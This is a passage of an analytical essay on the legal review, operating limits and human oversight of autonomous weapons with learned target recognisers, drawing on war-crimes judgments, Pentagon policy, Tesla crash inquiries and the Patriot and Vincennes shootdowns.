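The main contrary view is that ordinary reasonableness is enough. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, takes this view in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the think tank CNAS. He proposes that one deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack satisfies the need for human judgement. The weapon may then complete the attack unsupervised, within set limits of space and time. His example is a bomb that releases 40 Skeet submunitions,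 which attack within seconds. Supervising each one would take 40 operators. Work also warns that a blanket supervision requirement could push commanders towards less precise weapons. He notes that, according to one analysis, misidentification, mostly by people, caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan.

The US Army lawyer Miller makes a similar argument in *Command Responsibility*. He imagines a weapon that targets tanks and misidentifies vehicles slightly more often than a human does. Its commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, at hours with little traffic, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Attack helicopters would then be free to support infantry in the towns, where human pilots are better at telling fighters from residents. Miller would let the commander rely on the weapon as long as the commander's confidence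 in it is reasonable.

The ICRC and CNAS differ most over uncertainty. The ICRC holds that a commander who cannot predict a weapon's effects may not launch it. CNAS would have humans "take responsibility for the uncertainty" and for the range of possible outcomes, which could permit a launch that the ICRC would forbid. The ICRC's position is stronger on this point, because accepting responsibility afterwards does not protect the farmer on the tractor.

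However, there is little disagreement about the snow case. Work would require anyone who authorises an attack to have sufficient information about the weapon's expected performance, the target and the surroundings. Miller quotes a senior US Army legal adviser, Michael Meier, who thinks a commander must first consider what testing has shown the weapon can do reliably. A commander who has no test results for snow meets neither standard. This is good support for the derived duty, because even writers who reject the ICRC's reading start from the test results.

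After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed LOCAAS, a munition that could search 62 square miles (about 160 km²) for mobile missile launchers. Its tests succeeded, but according to CNAS, defence officials never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended strikes was too high, especially in larger or longer searches.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires of those who authorise use

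The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to use "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. Its glossary does not define appropriate care.

A later paragraph is more specific. It requires combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in a region or a field of warfare, to use these weapons in ways consistent with the weapons' design, testing, certification and approval, and with the operators' training. This is close to a duty to stay inside an operating envelope, but "consistent with" is looser than "only in the conditions of". A lawyer could argue that a launch over snow is consistent with tests that did not cover snow. That argument would be much harder to make if the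 approval expressly forbade such a launch.

The waiver for urgent military need covers only the senior review and its requirements, so these duties remain. An American officer could receive a weapon that had not been through the senior review and still have to use it consistently with whatever testing it had undergone. If it had undergone very little, the officer's duty would be hard to apply.

The directive also puts duties on people above the commander. The armed services must certify that operators have the necessary training and keep the training up to date so that commanders understand a weapon's limitations under realistic conditions, including enemy action. If nobody told the commander that the weapon had not been tested in snow, much of the fault lies with the people above the commander.

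The people who hold these duties may soon change. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed a twelfth combatant command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that preparations were under way by early December. If the new command sends autonomous weapons on missions, its commander will owe the duties of a combatant commander. If it only supplies them to regional commands, the duties over their use will stay with those commands, and the people who know the test results best may be in a different headquarters from the people who launch the weapons.

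### Two judgments about range and error

No court has ruled on a learned recogniser used outside its tested conditions. The nearest precedents are artillery cases from the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

On 2 and 3 May 1995, forces of the self-declared Serb republic in Croatia fired Orkan rockets at Zagreb. The Orkan is unguided and scatters bomblets, each lethal within ten metres. The two attacks killed seven people and injured 214. In 2007 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the republic's president, Milan Martić, of attacks on civilians, among other crimes.

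The Orkan rocket's maximum range was 50 km, and the launchers stood 47 to 51 km from Zagreb. At full range a rocket could miss by about 1,000 m in any direction. A circle of that radius covers about 3.1 km², 26 times the area of a 300 m by 400 m ministry complex in the city that housed military facilities. The judges found that the Orkan's characteristics and the range from which it was fired made it incapable of hitting specific targets. They concluded from the nature of the weapon and Martić's knowledge of its effects that he had wilfully made civilians the object of the attack.

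The Martić judgment is good authority for assessing a weapon by its performance in the conditions of use rather than at its best. It also shows that a commander's knowledge of poor performance can help prove intent. It does not establish a duty to stay inside tested conditions, because the court had figures showing that the Orkan was very inaccurate at long range, whereas the example weapon's error rate over snow is unknown. Martić had also threatened to attack Zagreb months earlier, and after the shelling he said publicly that he had ordered it in retaliation, so the case against him did not depend on the range alone.

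In the second case, a court used a performance limit without evidence for it. Ante Gotovina was the overall operational commander in the southern part of Operation Storm, Croatia's offensive of August 1995, according to the ICRC's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*. His artillery shelled four towns. About 900 shells landed in Knin, the largest, in two days, according to the news agency SENSE's report on the trial judgment.

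The trial judges allowed the artillery an error of 200 m. According to the International Crimes Database's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač*, they inferred that a shell that landed within 200 m of a legitimate target had been aimed at it, and that one that landed farther away could not have been an accident. The choice of margin mattered a great deal. In tportal's *Gotovina defence*, Gotovina's lawyers argued that only 13 of at least 1,205 shells, about 1%, fell outside the 400 m margin they attributed to the prosecution.

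On appeal in 2012, the judges unanimously rejected the way the trial chamber had arrived at the 200 m margin of error. According to the ICTY's transcript, they found nothing in the trial judgment to indicate that any evidence suggested that margin. They disagreed about what followed from this mistake, and a majority acquitted Gotovina. According to SENSE, Judge Agius, who dissented, pointed out that at least 50 shells had landed 300 to 700 m from the nearest military target, and that Gotovina's own artillery commander had put the artillery's error below 200 m.

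The appeal judgment shows that a numerical limit needs supporting evidence before a court can treat a breach as proof of an unlawful attack. A limit written into an approval because it looked sensible would be open to the same objection. Basing the limit on 14,400 recorded runs would make it much harder to dismiss, at least for the conditions those runs covered. The judges did not approve shelling 700 m from a target, set a better margin, or decide that performance limits are irrelevant.

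### What an exceeded limit proves in a criminal court

To prove that an unlawful attack was a war crime, prosecutors must also prove the accused person's state of mind, and courts have set different thresholds. In its 2003 judgment on the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a "wilful" attack on civilians can include a reckless one, in which the attacker knows of the risk and takes it anyway, but not a negligent one. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. The legal information service Case Matrix Network concludes that, under the statute's wording, recklessness may not be enough for attacks against protected buildings such as hospitals.

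Suppose a commander reads the snow limit, sees an image with snow on 40% of the area, and launches a weapon that kills a farmer on a tractor. The records prove that the commander knew the approval excluded snow and chose to ignore it, which is strong evidence of recklessness but doesn't prove that the commander wanted to hit a civilian or knew it would happen. A court using the older tribunal's standard might convict, but a conviction under the Rome Statute would be much harder to obtain.

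A commander who never opened the approval, by contrast, has been negligent, perhaps grossly negligent, and is more likely to face military discipline than a war crimes trial. Superiors can be criminally liable if they should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to act. According to the ICRC's extracts from an early decision in Martić's case, the charges against him included this kind of liability as an alternative to ordering the attack. Miller would apply the same doctrine to autonomous weapons, but it fits them awkwardly because a munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If nobody in the launch crew had a guilty mind, there may be no crime for the superior to answer for.

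Miller's argument is stronger after the first accident. When a guided bomb strays because of an unexpected fault, the commander who relied on its tested accuracy has probably not broken the law, but a commander who keeps using such bombs without investigating can no longer call the next error unforeseeable. The same applies to a weapon whose recogniser has already led it to strike a tractor in the snow. Miller adds that commanders must seek out reasonably available information, and that a superior who gave them a false account of the weapon's reliability may also be at fault.

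Operating within the approved conditions is no defence if civilians are plainly visible. For example, every condition may be met while the operator's screen shows children climbing on the launcher. The test results give the commander good reason to think the vehicle is a launcher, but they don't help determine whether killing the children would be excessive. If it would be, and the link works, the duty to cancel the attack applies immediately. An operator who watches the weapon continue its dive can see the people it is about to kill, and that knowledge is stronger evidence against the operator than exceeding any approved limit.

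Gotovina suggests that an officer who launches within a well-tested limit is better protected than one who relies on a vague phrase such as "suitable weather". If the army has no documented figure for its weapon's performance, a court may have to construct one years later. Precise limits may still make officers nervous, and an army might prefer vague ones, because breaching a precise limit gives prosecutors something clear to point to.

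### Written limits and technical locks

Car crashes provide the best-known evidence of how people treat written operating limits. In May 2016, a Tesla running its Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to use the steering function on limited-access roads, which have no such crossings, but they could also switch it on elsewhere. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and concluded that the risk of misuse would remain unless the systems themselves restricted their use to the conditions they were designed for. In 2017 it asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to add such safeguards.

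In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, again on a road outside the system's design conditions. The driver, who had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds earlier, died. The board found that Tesla's failure to limit the system to those conditions contributed to the crash. Tesla had told investigators that such limits did not apply to a driver-assistance system, because the driver decides where to use it.

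An army that leaves every limit to the launching officer takes much the same position. The comparison isn't exact, because soldiers receive orders and training that car buyers do not, and two crashes are too few to show how often people ignore a limit. But an officer with troops under fire has a stronger motive to ignore a limit than a driver on the way to work does.

A technical lock works only for conditions that the weapon can measure. The sample approval already uses locks for time, position and visibility. The weapon cannot measure snow on the ground, so that condition needs a weaker safeguard. The launch software could refuse to arm the weapon until two officers enter the time of the latest image and the highest snow cover in any square kilometre, and it would keep a record. The officers could not forget the check, although they could still enter false figures.

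A lock can also block a strike by mistake, for example when a dirty lens on a clear day looks like fog, and this may leave soldiers exposed. Although such errors make an override tempting, the example weapon should not have one in the field, because the approval gives no one at the launch site the authority to exceed the limits. If a lock is wrong too often, the manufacturer should repair the sensor and the reviewers should examine the change.

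### A launch checklist

Besides the approval's own conditions, the launch checklist needs checks for matters that the approval leaves to the commander's judgement. With the same invented weapon, they might look like this:

| Check | Who answers | If the answer is no or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Has headquarters confirmed every launch condition in the approval and recorded when each image or report was made? | Headquarters | Do not launch |
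| Will all the information still be within its age limits at the last possible strike? | Headquarters | Shorten the search or get new information |
| Are the confirmations free of contradiction by any later report? | Intelligence officer | Treat the condition as unconfirmed |
| Would a strike on a target be lawful even at the worst place in the area? | Commander, with a legal adviser | Redraw the area |
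| Have staff ruled out another weapon, a delay or a change of plan that would achieve a similar result with less danger to civilians? | Commander | Use the safer option |
| Have staff loaded the abort settings, the diversion site and the expiry time? | Launch crew | Do not launch |
| Will a named officer watch for new information, with authority to cancel? | Commander | Do not launch |
| **During the search:** is the area still free of reported civilians, friendly vehicles, snow, decoys and jamming? | Named officer | Cancel |
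| **After a strike:** did the weapon hit a permitted target? | Commander | Stop further launches and investigate |

The check for later reports matters because every approval condition can appear to hold on paper after the facts have changed. Suppose it is 13:10 on a February afternoon. A helicopter carrying wounded soldiers will cross the search area at 14:00, and headquarters believes an air-defence vehicle is hiding there. An image from 08:30 shows at most 4% snow in any square kilometre. The forecast is dry, with 4 km visibility. A drone detected no civilians at 12:40, and the only look-alikes are two tractors of a tested type. Headquarters can confirm every launch condition, but at 12:55 a patrol reported wet snow settling on the fields at the eastern edge.

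The commander should not launch at 13:10. The patrol's report is more recent than the image and contradicts the forecast, and commanders have to use information from all sources reasonably available to them. A drone can take a new image in 15 minutes. If that image shows no falling snow and less than 5% cover in every square kilometre, the commander can launch at 13:25 with the search limited to 30 minutes, so that it ends five minutes before the helicopter arrives.

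If the image shows too much snow, or snow still falling, the commander does not launch. The helicopter waits or takes a longer route, and the delay may harm the wounded. Some officers would accept the risk to the two tractor drivers to avoid that delay, but the army has no evidence of how the recogniser behaves in fresh wet snow, so the commander would be guessing at that risk. If the commander launches at 13:10 anyway and the weapon kills one of the drivers, pointing to the confirmed conditions will be a weak defence, because the patrol's message will be in the same log.

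## When an approval must be renewed, narrowed or withdrawn

The sample approval for the example weapon ends if anyone changes the recognition software, but an approval can also go out of date when the weapon stays the same. Local farmers may buy a new model of tractor, or officers may gradually start using the weapon for jobs the reviewers never considered.

### Changes to the weapon, its surroundings and its use

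Article 36 applies to "new" weapons but does not define the word. Buchan takes it to include an existing weapon after a material change. On this reading, defensive software needs a new review if a state alters it so that it can pursue attackers onto their own networks, but a drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel does not. Britain's stated practice is broader and calls for further review after any change in a system's use or capability. The Australian Department of Defence requires a legal review of any "materially modified" weapon before it enters service. *The weapon that changes after you field it*, a barrister's article from Pump Court Chambers, treats how much change makes a system new again as an open question.

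Buchan's drone example shows why the army should test a modified weapon before reviewers decide whether the change is legally material. A lighter version of the example weapon might shake more in the wind, and the blurred pictures could raise its error rate. Nobody can tell from the drawings whether that change is material. The army should therefore test any change that could affect the camera's images or the recogniser's output, and give the reviewers the results.

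| What has changed | New tests? | New legal review? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained recogniser | Yes, in all approved conditions | Yes, but a short one if the results and limits stay the same |
| New camera or other sensor | Yes, in all approved conditions | Yes |
| Software unrelated to recognition, navigation or limits | A check that those functions still work | Only if the check finds a difference |
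| A new tractor model or camouflage net in the area | Yes, against that item | Yes, to add it to the annexes |
| An ally buys one of the target vehicles | No, because the camera cannot see who owns it | Yes, to decide whether the type stays on the list |
| Officers want to use the weapon for a new purpose | Yes, unless earlier tests covered it | Yes |
| The state accepts new legal obligations | Only if they require new evidence | Yes |

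The U.S. Department of Defense directive also sets different conditions for new testing and new approval. The armed services must monitor whether changes in a weapon's design or operational environment require more testing. Only "modified versions" that differ enough to fall outside the earlier approval need new senior approval. This wording leaves some doubt about whether an unmodified weapon needs new approval for use in new surroundings, but the duty to monitor clearly covers that case.

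Gradual drift in how a weapon is used is the hardest change to notice because it can happen without anyone deciding on it. Officers might launch only over open fields in March, accept a few houses at the edge of the area by June because nothing has gone wrong, and have the weapon searching villages by September. Someone has to compare the launches with the approval to see how far practice has moved from it.

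### Weapons that keep learning

The vast majority of AI systems run with fixed parameters after deployment, according to an article on civilian machinery by the certification company Intertek (2025). Keeping the parameters fixed is also the usual approach for weapons, because earlier tests then remain evidence about the version the army is using.

The main drawback of a frozen recogniser is delay. If the enemy repaints its launchers, the weapon may miss them until the manufacturer has retrained the recogniser and the army has tested the new version. A weapon that learned in the field might adapt within days, but it might also learn to misidentify objects, because nobody there reliably labels its images and a strike can destroy the evidence of what the object was. The example weapon would learn little by itself, because it flies for 40 minutes and then explodes. Reusable drones, or a fleet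 that pooled its data, could learn much more.

An article in The Strategist warns that such learning could make the original review redundant. A common proposal is to repeat the review in the field at intervals. But Article 36 requires a state to assess a weapon before using it, and a learning weapon reviewed once a month may act for weeks in ways that nobody has reviewed. Each review must therefore cover the weapon's present behaviour and whatever it could reasonably be expected to learn before the next review.

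How much a weapon may learn between reviews depends on the legal risk of what it learns. Learning to aim slightly ahead of a moving launcher may be acceptable, as long as it does not increase the danger to civilians. Learning to accept weaker evidence that an object is a launcher, or to strike closer to civilians, would need a new review first. If engineers cannot confine the learning to changes that are acceptable between reviews, the army should freeze the model.

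One way to confine the learned part is to keep the tested recogniser alongside it and let the learned part only refuse targets. The weapon then cannot strike anything that the tested recogniser would reject. But a weapon that refuses more launchers searches for longer and may therefore meet more tractors.

Buchan proposes waiting for a material change before reviewing a weapon again. This is practical for a frozen model because its manufacturer knows when it changed. If a weapon keeps learning, someone has to examine it to find out whether a change is material, which is already much of the work of a review. Four weapons that learn separately may each need their own examination, and a front-line unit is unlikely to have the experts to do this.

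### Recording what the weapon does

In the Lieber Institute article that proposed functional reviews, Copeland also describes a "governance stage", in which a state monitors whether a weapon remains lawful in service. The campaign group Article 36, working with a Harvard law clinic, draws a similar lesson from other regulators and suggests procedures that trigger further review when new evidence of harm appears. Neither specifies how much evidence is enough. The sample approval could do so with these extra paragraphs, whose numbers are again invented:

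> (8) The weapon shall transmit a record of every approach, refusal, alarm, strike and abort during flight, with the conditions it measured and its software version. The army shall investigate every incomplete record. (9) Each week, an analyst outside the launching unit shall compare these records, and the information used for each launch, with the approved conditions. (10) After any false engagement, all units shall stop launching until the reviewers have examined the cause. The reviewers shall suspend the approval if they find three false engagements in a block of 100 approaches to look-alikes, or 16 monitor alarms in a block of 100 encounters. (11) Any commander may narrow the conditions of use at once. Only the reviewers may widen them or lift a suspension. (12) This approval expires after six months.

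The weapon has to transmit its records because the explosion destroys anything stored on board. Jamming can block the transmission, so records are most likely to be missing from flights where the enemy interfered. An analyst who left those flights out would make the weapon look safer than it is.

### How many errors are too many

The tests supported a rate below 1% per run at a look-alike in each approved combination of conditions. To check that figure in the field, the analyst counts false engagements in 100 approaches to objects that were not permitted targets. If the approaches are independent and the true rate is p, the chance of at least k errors in n approaches is

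P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, with i running from 0 to k − 1.

If the true error rate is exactly 1%, the chance of three or more errors in 100 approaches is 7.9%, and the chance of four or more is 1.8%. Under the usual 5% convention, the army should therefore reject the tested rate after four errors in 100 approaches.

A test also needs power, which is the chance that it detects a problem that really exists:

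| True rate per approach | Chance of three or more errors in 100 | Chance of four or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | Less than 0.001% |
| 1% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 32% | 14% |
| 5% | 88% | 74% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The sample approval uses a threshold of three, although this does not meet the 5% convention. At a true rate of 5%, it leads to suspension 88% of the time, compared with 74% for the other threshold, and it would almost never suspend a weapon whose true rate was 0.1%. Neither threshold reliably detects a doubling from 1% to 2%, so a block with no suspension is weak evidence that the rate has not changed.

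These figures hold only if the army discovers every false engagement. If it finds only half of them, a true rate of 5% looks like 2.5%, and the chance of reaching three in 100 falls from 88% to 46%. Investigators cannot always visit the site of a strike in enemy territory, so undiscovered false engagements may be the test's biggest weakness.

The army should stop launches after one false engagement while someone looks for the cause. Three false engagements would justify suspending the approval. For an equal mix of the approved combinations, the tests supported a false engagement rate of about 0.02% per approach. At that rate, the chance of even one false engagement in 100 approaches is only about 2%.

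Monitor alarms can give an earlier warning, since they are more common and usually harm nobody. Suppose the monitor raised an alarm in 10% of test encounters. If that rate still holds, the chance of 16 or more alarms in 100 encounters is 4%, but if the rate has doubled to 20%, the chance is 87%. Reviewers could not tell from the count whether the surroundings have changed or the monitor has become worse, but either would be a reason to suspend the approval until they knew.

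### Narrowing, widening and expiry

A commander who hears that families are returning to a district can remove it from the search area within minutes. This requires no new tests because the remaining area was already approved. The commander can restore the district if the families leave again, since the approval never changed. But if the restriction was imposed after the weapon made an error, only the reviewers should lift it.

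Widening an approval takes much longer. Adding snow cover would create 24 new combinations of conditions, and at 300 test runs each, that is 7,200 runs. Four teams each doing 20 runs a day would need 90 days of suitable winter weather, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout. Field records would not help much, because an army that has obeyed the limits has no launches over snow.

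Some questions need only operational legal advice, as participants noted at the 2023 expert meeting that Buchan cites. A legal adviser could judge whether a hamlet counts as a village under the approval, but should not decide that the weapon is safe over villages.

An expiry date lets reviewers find changes that nobody reported. After six months without any errors or changes, they might renew the approval based on the records and 300 new runs in the conditions the army now expects. The four teams could finish these runs in about four days. But an approval may expire in the middle of a campaign, when officers will press for renewal whatever the records show, so the army should start the renewal tests at least a month before the expiry date.

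### Updates and reviews at different speeds

Armies and manufacturers don't seem to publish how often they update fielded weapons with learned guidance, or how long legal reviews of those weapons take. In 2022, Gregory Allen wrote in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that no American defence organisation had tried to take a weapon through the senior review. So at that time, nobody could have measured how long that review took.

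There is better evidence that governments want to move faster. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports a presidential order to speed up adoption. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), the new procedures took effect on 8 September. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November the defence secretary reissued a memo meant to reform lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Developers also have more material for retraining. The company Enabled Intelligence plans to use 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine to train AI for drones, according to *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026).

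None of this gives an update interval, but testing of the example weapon could fall behind its updates. The full test programme of 14,400 runs takes six months, so if the manufacturer retrained the recogniser every month, the army would finish testing version 3 when version 9 was ready.

### Proposals for faster review

Allen proposes approving a family of updates in advance. Senior reviewers would assess how the developers produce new training data and test each update, and would list the new features that require another full review. Allen compares this to how the car industry handles software updates. The current American directive seems to allow this approach, since a modified weapon needs new senior approval only if it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval.

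The main objection is that reviewers would be approving a recogniser that does not exist yet. Retraining can have unexpected effects. In Shaya's radar experiments, new images of some vehicle types made a network worse at recognising others. A Pentagon page, USD(R&E)'s *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, also warns that learned systems often change chaotically when their input varies slightly. An update that improves recognition over wet fields could therefore make it worse over dry ones.

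Frequent updates also give a developer more chances to pass a test by luck, just as repeated test series do. If twelve monthly versions all have a true error rate of 1%, the chance that at least one completes 300 runs without an error is 45%.

A narrow version of Allen's proposal is still worth trying. The reviewers could approve updates in advance only for the same targets, camera and operating limits. Each new version would first process recordings from the original test runs, which would quickly show whether it had become worse at something. It would then go through 300 new live runs, because developers might tune later versions to the recordings. Those runs would support a rate below 1% for the tested mix, but not for each of the 48 combinations. The army should therefore repeat the full programme periodically and accept weaker evidence for the updates in between.

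Other proposals would bring lawyers in earlier. In the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja compare buying some military AI to buying a service, because it keeps changing after delivery. They urge states to schedule legal reviews within faster procurement. The Pump Court Chambers article recommends that developers keep detailed change logs and supply test evidence with every update. This would save time but make reviewers more dependent on evidence chosen by the seller. The article presents quick review as a commercial advantage, as one might expect from a barrister advising manufacturers.

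Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the Pentagon to limit its existing waivers for urgent cases and make its reviews transparent. An opinion article published by AFCEA, an American defence electronics association, instead proposes removing a testing requirement so that military software can improve faster and programmers can work on other things. For the example weapon, a commander would then lose the only evidence of how often the new version mistakes a tractor for a launcher.

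## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988

Armed forces used automated air defences for decades before weapons used machine learning to recognise targets, and some of those systems killed the wrong people. In 2003, American Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Many of the official inquiries' findings are public, so both cases can help test whether a written operating envelope and a run-time monitor would have saved lives. They probably would have in the Patriot shootdowns. The Vincennes is a much weaker example because its crew had the correct information and misread it.

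### The Tornado

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station. The computer classifies whatever the radar tracks, and in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, says Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop short-range ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

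Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically. It received no answer, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that several safeguards had failed together.

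The Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other signs, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. There was a procedure for aircraft with a broken IFF, but the airmen could follow it only if they knew about the fault. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes might not have helped if the power failure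 had silenced both modes, but the inquiry counted their absence as a contributory factor.

The crew also had little information to check the symbol against. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had about one minute to decide, far longer than most drivers need to take over from an automated car, but the army had trained them to engage early and trust the system. According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was about to change.

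American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This is compatible with the British findings because the rules were part of the problem, as they let a missing reply count towards classifying an object as hostile. Under the example weapon's approval, missing information instead prevents a launch.

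### A bombed radar and a lost Hornet

Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that, in another incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American F-16 fighter, which bombed the battery's radar. The pilot believed the radar belonged to an enemy missile system. The public summary of the board's report has only one sentence on this case, so it is weak evidence about the cause, but it does show that aircrew as well as Patriot batteries misidentified friendly forces.

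On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back from a mission. UPI (2003) reported that White had named American Patriots as one of his main worries in his last e-mail home.

*Patriot Wars*, by Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes a safeguard that commanders added after the Tornado's loss. To get a second look at each target, they left batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher to ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched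 for the nonexistent missile and found White's jet.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, officially concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Its published summary did not explain why, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. In Hawley's version, by contrast, the crews were firing at a radar track that matched no real object and may never have known that they had engaged an aircraft. Hawley's account is personal and dates from 14 years after the event, but it explains more. It also makes the agreement between the two batteries weaker evidence, because if the same interference affected both radars, the second report added little to the first.

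After the second shootdown, the US Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

Patriot did very well against the targets it was meant for. According to the Defense Science Board, nine ballistic missiles threatened defended areas, and Patriot intercepted eight of them and probably the ninth. Patriot units did not fire at another six because of where those missiles were likely to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

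In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged. The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for these conditions. It estimated that the roughly 60 batteries in the field had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault was likely to kill someone.

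Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of one in 20,500, far below the 1% limit that the example weapon's tests supported. But those two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's eleven engagements. At the same rate per sortie, nine sorties, one for each missile engaged, would have produced an expected 9 / 20,500 ≈ 0.0004 mistaken shootdowns. (This treats all sorties as equally exposed, although many never came near a battery.) Expected mistakes rise with the number of friendly aircraft exposed, and the sample approval limits the number of look-alikes in the search area for the same reason. No comparable limit applied to how many friendly aircraft could fly past a Patriot battery in automatic mode.

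Testers could hardly have demonstrated such a low rate in advance. By the 3/n rule, they would have needed about 61,500 flights past a battery without a mistake, which is more than the coalition flew in the war. But they didn't need to measure the average rate, because the danger was concentrated in particular conditions, such as an aircraft with a dead IFF descending towards a battery with poor communications. The Defense Science Board says that the encrypted IFF mode had performed badly in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Hawley adds that operational tests before the war had produced some of the same kinds of incident.

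Patriot also once had a suitable written limit on its automatic mode. According to Hawley, engineers adapted that mode from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system meant to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft would have been in the way, and commanders would have accepted almost any risk. Patriot works much lower, where aircraft and missiles share the sky and are easier to confuse. When the army fielded Patriot in 1984, official guidance therefore told units not to use automatic mode.

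The army later upgraded Patriot to engage ballistic missiles, which move too fast for a human to handle each step of an engagement. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no friendly losses, and the army came to rely on the mode. Hawley warned against this reliance in an unpublished 1992 paper. The new task justified some automation, but nobody replaced the old limit with one that defined when automatic fire was safe. Weekly comparisons of launches with an approval are meant to catch this kind of gradual drift.

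### Iran Air Flight 655

The US Navy developed Aegis, a system of radar, computers, displays and missiles, mainly to protect aircraft carriers from massed missile attacks on the open ocean. A ship there can often detect an attacker far away and has time to study it. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser Vincennes was in the southern Persian Gulf, near an airfield at Bandar Abbas that Iranian fighters shared with airliners.

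The main account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), known as the Fogarty report after the admiral who led the inquiry. On the morning of the shootdown, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter, and the cruiser and a frigate were soon fighting two groups of small boats. During the fight, Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the Vincennes first detected the aircraft, and about four minutes after he heard of a possible threat. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

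The fight made all of this harder. One of the ship's guns jammed, and Rogers ordered a hard turn to bring the other into position, which sent loose objects flying across the combat information centre, where the crew tracked ships and aircraft. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the airline schedule but missed Flight 655, partly because of poor light, a time-zone difference and the flight's delay.

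The Vincennes received a civilian IFF code from the airliner, but it also once picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had pointed the IFF equipment at the airfield, and its setting did not automatically follow the aircraft. The military code may therefore have come from a military aircraft on the ground, with atmospheric conditions carrying the signal unusually far. An operator announced an F-14, and the crew kept that identification. A simple program could have warned them that the equipment was no longer set to the airliner's distance.

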